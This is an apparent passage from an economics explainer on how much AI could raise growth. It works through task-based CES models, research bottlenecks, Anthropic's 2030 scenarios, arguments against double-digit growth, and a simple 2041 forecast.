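The economy would also need enough machines to do the new tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, of which 5 percent wears out each year. For capital to grow by 30 percent a year, the economy would have to invest 88 percent of its output, compared with the 20 percent they assume. If machines improved by 10 percent a year, about as fast as in the fast version, investing around 60 percent would be enough. At that rate of improvement, better machines alone could supply growth of 10 percent, and the economy would need to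 invest only 12.5 percent of its output to replace what wore out.

These requirements are easier to meet for computer work than for physical work, because better algorithms can quickly make existing chips more productive, while existing robots are still limited by their hardware. *GATE* (2025), an interactive model on Epoch AI's website, links automation to advances in computing power and algorithms. In the model, a large investment in data centres can speed up automation within a few years, so that it no longer follows its trend since 1950.

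On these numbers, growth of around 10 percent a year is plausible while people still do many tasks, if AI raises the automation rate several-fold and displaced workers find new jobs quickly. Growth of 30 percent a year for a decade would also require either far more investment than the United States has ever made in peacetime or machines that improve much faster than the computer industry's did.

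## Bottlenecks in research

Faster research could remove many of the other bottlenecks. Better robots would take over physical work, and new materials would reduce the need for scarce resources. But some research tasks, such as growing cells or running a particle accelerator, may stay slow however capable AI becomes.

### How much discovery speeds up

Economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula for how quickly people and machines make progress. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds one from tasks. (He and Charles Jones are different people, though they wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion together.) It has the same CES form as the law firm example:

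speed of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is what the researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells, and r is the output of each research task. ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. The exponent θ has the same role as ρ in the earlier formula, so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5.

In this model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money to whichever tasks are holding it back. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than labour. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, research progresses only 2.25 times as fast. This overstates the gain, because much of the non-labour money pays for buildings, materials and instruments that intelligence cannot replace. If AI does half of the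 machines' tasks and only those improve, research progresses 1.44 times as fast.

Larger gains require machines to take over researchers' tasks too. If people keep a fraction h of their tasks, s is the share of spending that does not go to labour, and machines do everything else at no cost, progress speeds up by

(1/(h(1 − s)))^(1/(1 − σ))

In the table, s is one third. The last column shows a variation of the model in which laboratories cannot find more people for the remaining tasks.

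| Researchers' tasks that machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, no extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 48 times | 225 times | 15 times |

How many research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Benjamin Jones counts a tenfold speed-up as transformative. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, a speed-up that large is impossible until machines take over about half of researchers' tasks. To achieve it, machines would need to become roughly 100 times more productive than they are now if they did 60 percent of the tasks, and about 10 times more productive if they did 80 percent.

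The figure of 225 in the table applies to a single laboratory, which can hire more experimenters at the going wage. If every laboratory tried to hire more at once, they would compete for the same people and wages would rise. The last column is therefore a better guide to the first few years of a speed-up across all laboratories.

The formula also gives only the immediate effect, which fades if ideas get harder to find. Faster research in only some fields runs into what Benjamin Jones calls a double bottleneck, because the Baumol effect then holds back the wider economy. Suppose half of all spending goes to products whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year, and the other half to products whose productivity rises by 1 percent. If σ between the two groups is 0.5, overall growth starts at 5.5 percent but falls to 3.6 percent after 20 years and 1.9 percent after 50.

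Even small increases in productivity growth have large effects over time. If growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, a 44 percent increase, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

The main evidence for a σ of 0.5 in research is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical one. But the study measured how team members combine, so it is only indirect evidence about how AI and people do. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, multiplies the productivity of four stages: choosing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. He warns that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process. But when the stages are multiplied, as in the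 O-ring formula, a tenfold gain in generating ideas raises output tenfold even if testing never improves. That seems too optimistic for any field that depends on slow experiments.

### How far physical experiments matter

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, presents scenarios for research output in different fields. If researchers made full use of what AI can already do, output in statistics and computer science would roughly double. If AI did every step that needs no physical work, output would rise about 15-fold in those two fields but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, according to EconoTimes.

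In Benjamin Jones's formula, physical work's share of a field's costs limits how much the field can speed up. With σ at 0.5 and everything else free, the limit is 16-fold if physical work accounts for a quarter of costs and fourfold if it accounts for half.

*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, notes that these are scenarios rather than forecasts. Actual use is narrower. Anthropic classified 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 and surveyed 528 researchers. The researchers rated generating ideas and collecting data as their most important tasks, but mainly used Claude for data analysis and writing. They hardly used it for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's data, with reading and writing making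 up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

AI may already be moving the bottleneck towards laboratory work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, but reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check AI's output.

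The extra hypotheses can still help if AI picks the best ones to test, just as better compounds would yield more drugs from the same number of trials. But this gain has a limit. If 5 of every 100 tested ideas work today, perfect choices could raise discoveries at most 20-fold without more experiments.

Counting papers can exaggerate how much AI advances research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of the natural sciences in which researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 percent. Productive scientists may also adopt AI sooner, so AI probably did not cause the whole difference in output. In the paper's model, AI at first encourages firms to attempt more radical inventions. Past a certain level of automation, firms may turn to safer, smaller inventions, because rivals also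 innovate faster and leave them less time to profit from a breakthrough.

### Why research adds so little by 2030

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent, even in the extreme case, where AI raises GDP by 32 percent. In the model, AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so research spending also ends up 32 percent higher. This raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to at most about 2.2 percent, and most of the extra spending comes after 2027. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

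The long-run effect is larger but still modest. Korinek and colleagues assume that 1 percent more research eventually produces 0.35 percent more ideas. The extra spending would therefore raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but this would take decades.

Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound because their model leaves out important feedback between research and automation. In their model, new ideas make people more productive at their tasks but do not help machines take over those tasks, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model they do. If AI speeds up its own development, the benefit appears in the savings per task that Korinek and colleagues assume for each scenario, not in the 0.6 percent.

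The estimate may also be too low because it assumes that research spending follows GDP, which means AI cannot help research more than it helps the economy as a whole. Yet Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations do. The small effect by 2030 is therefore good evidence that extra research spending takes effect slowly, but it is only weak evidence about what automating research directly would do.

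### When faster research keeps accelerating

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek included more of this feedback in a 2026 paper. Their model has a network of research fields in which progress in one field can help others. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, the paper shows that growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. Korinek also worked on the scenarios for 2030, so the two results reflect different assumptions and time horizons more than a disagreement between researchers.

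Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that each 1 percent rise in TFP increases the research needed to maintain the same growth rate by 3.1 percent. In Benjamin Jones's formula, with σ at 0.5 and the automated tasks almost free, research output rises by about 2 percent whenever machines take over 1 percent of the research tasks that humans still do. By a rough calculation, if the research budget stays fixed and TFP is growing by 1 percent a year, growth speeds up only if machines take over more than about 1.6 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At 10 percent TFP growth, the threshold is about 15 percent.

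Growth can keep accelerating only if automation does too. This could happen if each improvement in AI makes the next tasks easier to automate, but it cannot continue if people always do some of the essential research tasks.

Delays between discovering an idea and using it can also slow research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a laboratory whose discoveries improve its own researchers only after a fixed time, such as the months a training run takes. In the version without randomness, any delay prevents output from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be very fast. If the feedback is strong enough to double the exponent after each delay, a tenfold improvement becomes roughly hundredfold after one delay and ten-thousandfold after the next. Delays of months would therefore do little to make such growth manageable, whereas clinical trials that take years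 would hold back medicine for much longer.

### Computing power and AI researchers

AI research has few physical steps, so it should be one of the first fields to speed up. Its most likely bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, progress would depend on how easily thinking can replace experiments.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first specification gave a σ of about 2.6, which would make the two good substitutes. Their second gave a σ of roughly zero, which would make computing power a strict bottleneck.

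The two results differ because they count computing power differently. Suppose computing power becomes 2.5 times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by giving each researcher ten times as much. The amount per researcher has changed far more than the price, which implies a σ of 2.5. Now suppose that an experiment on the scale of the best models also needs ten times as much computing power as before. Each experiment is then four times as expensive relative to pay, but each researcher still runs the same number of them, so σ is zero.

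The first way of counting fits if researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, and the second fits if new methods have to be tested at full scale. AI companies do a lot of both, so the true value of σ probably lies between the two estimates. Four companies are also too few to determine it, and they seldom publish how much computing power they use for research. Forecasters should therefore try values of σ above and below 1. If σ is above 1, AI could greatly speed up its own development on existing chips. If σ is near zero, adding AI researchers stops helping once the chips are fully in use, unless they find ways to run experiments with less computing power.

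In November 2026, METR published more direct evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which was based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. This makes it unlikely that limited computing power prevents extra research labour from adding anything. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Progress may also be faster on well-specified tasks than on the messier work that most jobs involve.

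Faster progress has come with much higher spending. In a chart posted by Seb Krier and described by EconoTimes, each $1 billion of AI spending in 2024 bought a gain of 6.58 points on an index that METR tracks. By the third quarter of 2026, it bought only 0.76 points, so each point cost nearly nine times as much. Some of that money pays for serving customers rather than research, so the increase overstates how much harder progress has become.

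Partial automation would also produce about a doubling. In Benjamin Jones's formula with σ at 0.5, removing only 29 percent of research costs is enough. METR's finding therefore shows that AI can speed up a field with few physical steps while people still do much of the work, but it is too early to tell whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

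## Forecasts of output for the next fifteen years

To predict when these effects will occur, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the economy's work AI will do in a given year. Differences in that estimate explain much of the gap between forecasts of 2 percent and 15 percent growth.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues for the US economy. In all three, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and AI can do only cognitive work. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year.

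| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, weighted by pay | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks actually done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI works alone instead of assisting a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
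| **GDP above the path without AI** | – | **1.6%** | **8.3%** | **32.4%** |
| GDP growth over the previous year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock above the path without AI | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Unemployment | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude. The 10 percent is a cautious reading of a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI. The 2030 values are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Multiplying the first two rows puts AI's share of the work at about 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and 4, 12 or 30 percent in 2030.

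If workers could change jobs freely, the model's approximate solution would reduce to

ln(GDP relative to the path without AI) ≈ m·d·[0.91a + 0.78p(1 − v − a/2)]

Here m and d are the values in the first two rows of the table, p is the share of AI's work that it does alone, and v is the number of new human tasks per automated task. The gain per task, a, is in logarithms, so a 57 percent gain becomes 0.45. The first term in the brackets is mainly the saving on each task. The second arises because capital takes over tasks from workers, who can then do other work. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.12 × 0.72 = 0.086, or 9 percent more GDP, which is close to the full model's 8.3 percent.

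The formula also shows which inputs cause the spread. The next table starts from the substantial scenario and replaces some of its inputs with those from the other two scenarios.

| Inputs replaced | GDP gain with modest values | GDP gain with extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI does (m and d) | 2.9% | 24% |
| Gain per task (a) | 7.8% | 12% |
| Automation and new tasks (p and v) | 6.4% | 12% |

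The GDP gain depends mostly on the share of work that AI does and hardly at all on σ, because even in the extreme scenario AI only makes tasks about twice as productive. Solving that scenario exactly, with workers free to move, gives a gain of 43 percent at a σ of 0.5 and 41 percent at 0.2. The published figure of 32 percent is lower mainly because displaced workers take time to find other jobs.

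The extreme scenario's weakest point is investment. Korinek and colleagues assume a capital stock worth 3.5 years of output, so 56 percent more capital would cost about two years of US GDP, or roughly $66 trillion, spent over three and a half years. The five largest cloud companies planned to spend a little over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than past saving rates would supply, but argue that investors worldwide can finance computing equipment and that it can be built within a year or two. When they make capital harder to obtain, the gain in the extreme scenario falls to 21 percent. Even that would take more than a year's GDP in extra capital, so a 32 percent gain by 2030 looks too high unless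 AI can do the work with much less equipment.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The public's expectations are close to the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use, then ran the answers through the model. The median GDP gain for 2030 was 8.6 percent, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Companies' investment plans imply a similar figure. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model that infers expected gains from AI spending, and its moderate case adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. This estimate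 is too high if companies are overspending to beat their rivals.

### The case against double-digit growth

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth and divided them into those of AI insiders and those of economists and institutions. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups disagree more because of their starting beliefs than because of their beliefs about AI.

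Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, give the economists' case. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, because the economy no longer runs short of workers once machines can replace them. But they argue that double-digit growth would require five things at once:

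1. Machines take over work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce and don't shift to things that need human work or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology advance explosively.

The first two conditions are the weak-link argument in another form and the strongest part of the case. The fifth is not strictly necessary for a few years of fast growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15 percent even though faster research has added only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas. The fourth is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a single disaster lowers growth only in the year it happens. The damage would have to increase every year to hold growth down for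 a decade.

An outcome that requires five conditions can be unlikely even if each condition is probable. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only 17 percent. The combination is more likely than that because the conditions are linked. An AI that can automate most jobs can probably automate much of research too.

Moll and Imas also recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Doubling output by then requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent. The question helps catch careless forecasts, but a tenfold increase may seem absurd only because people's intuitions come from an economy that grows by 2 percent a year.

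Moll has bet money on slower growth. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession would not count on its own. Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, so they break even on average if the probability of such growth is 20 percent.

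The bet tests a narrower claim than the essay makes, because Moll would still win if growth reached 12 percent. He would lose around the start of 2030 under Anthropic's extreme scenario. The scenario's 15.4 percent growth is a change in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6 percent, or about 16 percent per person.

### The case for fast growth

Epoch AI's GATE model also treats tasks as complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 (ρ = −0.65), but it produces much faster growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

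Under the earlier formula for free tasks, if the automated tasks account for 30 percent of costs and nobody changes jobs, output rises by 73 percent at a σ of 0.6, or 20 percent a year over three years. At a σ of 0.3, it rises by only 17 percent, or 5 percent a year. GATE's result therefore depends on a fairly high σ as well as very fast automation. A σ of 0.6 is reasonable over a decade but optimistic over three years.

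GATE and Anthropic's model are more similar than their headline forecasts. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work, as in GATE, and growth is about 15 percent. Most of the difference between a forecast of 5 percent growth and one of 20 percent is in how soon AI does that much of the work.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI's abilities to arrive very soon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in August, when they added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

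All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These milestones describe what AI can do, so a forecast of GDP has to add assumptions about adoption and bottlenecks. Suppose AI can do all cognitive work by the end of 2028, that this work accounts for a third of costs, and that σ is 0.5. If nobody changes jobs, GDP grows by about 5.8 percent a year if firms hand half of this work to AI over the following five years, and by 10.6 percent a year if they hand over all of it. Someone can therefore accept the AI Futures Project's dates and still agree with Moll and Imas about growth, if they expect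 adoption to be slow and robots to take longer.

### Weak consumer demand

Most of these models assume that firms can sell whatever they produce. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. If the owners of capital neither spend nor invest the extra money, firms will not find enough buyers.

In a BIS model, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to capital owners, who spend less. Companies then expect fewer customers for their next invention and stop investing in it. Growth rises at first but later falls below its old rate of 2 percent. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) similarly argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that investment takes a growing share of output, leaving a smaller consumer market and less reward for innovation.

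Unlike a shortage of human work, this is a problem that governments can fix and better AI cannot. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds that lower interest rates can turn an AI slump into a boom, though AI also makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Korinek and colleagues calculate that even in the extreme scenario, transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI.

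In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas concludes that output would fall only under unrealistic assumptions, but that weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. The BIS result also depends on how much innovation relies on consumer spending, which nobody has measured for AI. Weak demand is therefore a good reason to lower a growth forecast that assumes very fast automation, but it matters little for one in which labour's share of income barely changes.

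A related criticism is that forecasters concentrate on supply. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) points out that few economic studies of AI examine what people will want from the higher productivity.

### US growth in late 2026

In September 2026, Moll and Imas still put current growth at about 2 percent a year, the rate Anthropic's model assumes for an economy without AI. Investment in AI has helped keep the world economy growing, according to BIS. But building a data centre raises GDP as soon as a company pays for it, even if the AI it runs never raises productivity.

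Productivity data are therefore better evidence, and they are mixed. BIS finds that US sectors more exposed to AI have had larger productivity gains but slower employment growth than others. For the economy as a whole, Wolfers (2026) wrote in late November in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that people were still waiting for AI's productivity boom.

This evidence rules out very little, because Anthropic's three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP up to mid-2026. An ordinary recession or a good year for exports could easily hide a difference that small. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

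The share of work that AI does should distinguish the scenarios sooner. To rise from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to the levels assumed for 2030, it would have to grow by 35 percent a year in the modest scenario, 85 percent in the substantial one and 140 percent in the extreme one. At those rates, AI would do about 1.9, 2.6 or 3.4 percent of the work by mid-2027. Existing surveys are too rough to measure such differences reliably, but two or three more years of rapid growth would be easy to detect.

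### A forecast for 2041

A reader can make a fifteen-year forecast by choosing three numbers:

- **The share of costs, s, that AI takes over by 2041.** Suppose cognitive work, physical work and capital each account for a third of costs today. If AI does half of the cognitive work and a tenth of the physical work, s is 20 percent. This number should already allow for slow adoption and for laws that require a person.
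- **σ.** The central value is 0.5.
- **How much of the freed labour goes into other work.** The central value is half, either because half of the displaced workers find new jobs or because all of them do but are half as productive there.

Labour accounts for two thirds of costs, so tasks with a 20 percent share employ 30 percent of workers. If half of that labour moves, 85 percent of the workforce does what 70 percent used to do. The amount of remaining work therefore rises by a factor w of 85/70, or 1.21, if investment supplies enough equipment. Suppose also that AI does ten times as much of the automated work as people did. Output relative to the path without AI is then

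Y = [(1 − s)·w^ρ + s·10^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ at 0.5, this becomes 1/(0.8/1.21 + 0.2/10), or 1.47. The table adds baseline growth of 2 percent a year, the rate without AI, and changes one input at a time except in the last two rows.

| Case | GDP relative to the path without AI | Average growth, 2026–2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.47 | 4.7% |
| AI takes over 10% of costs | 1.19 | 3.2% |
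| AI takes over 50% of costs | 4.0 | 11.9% |
| σ = 0.3 | 1.34 | 4.0% |
| σ = 0.75 | 1.67 | 5.6% |
| None of the freed labour moves | 1.22 | 3.4% |
| All of the freed labour moves | 1.72 | 5.8% |
| All three inputs low | 1.05 | 2.3% |
| All three inputs high | 6.1 | 15.1% |

The central case falls within Moll and Imas's baseline. Double-digit growth would require AI to take over tasks that make up about half of all costs, for example all cognitive work and half of physical work. Anyone who expects AI to reach that share by 2041 has reason to forecast very fast growth, even with a σ of 0.5. A share of 10 percent would not justify that forecast at any value of σ.

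Growth would probably start slowly and speed up. If it rose steadily from 2 percent and averaged 4.7 percent, it would reach about 7.4 percent by 2041. The forecast also assumes that other technologies would have kept growth at 2 percent without AI. If they would have produced only 1 percent, as Jones's reading of history allows, average growth in the central case would be 3.6 percent.
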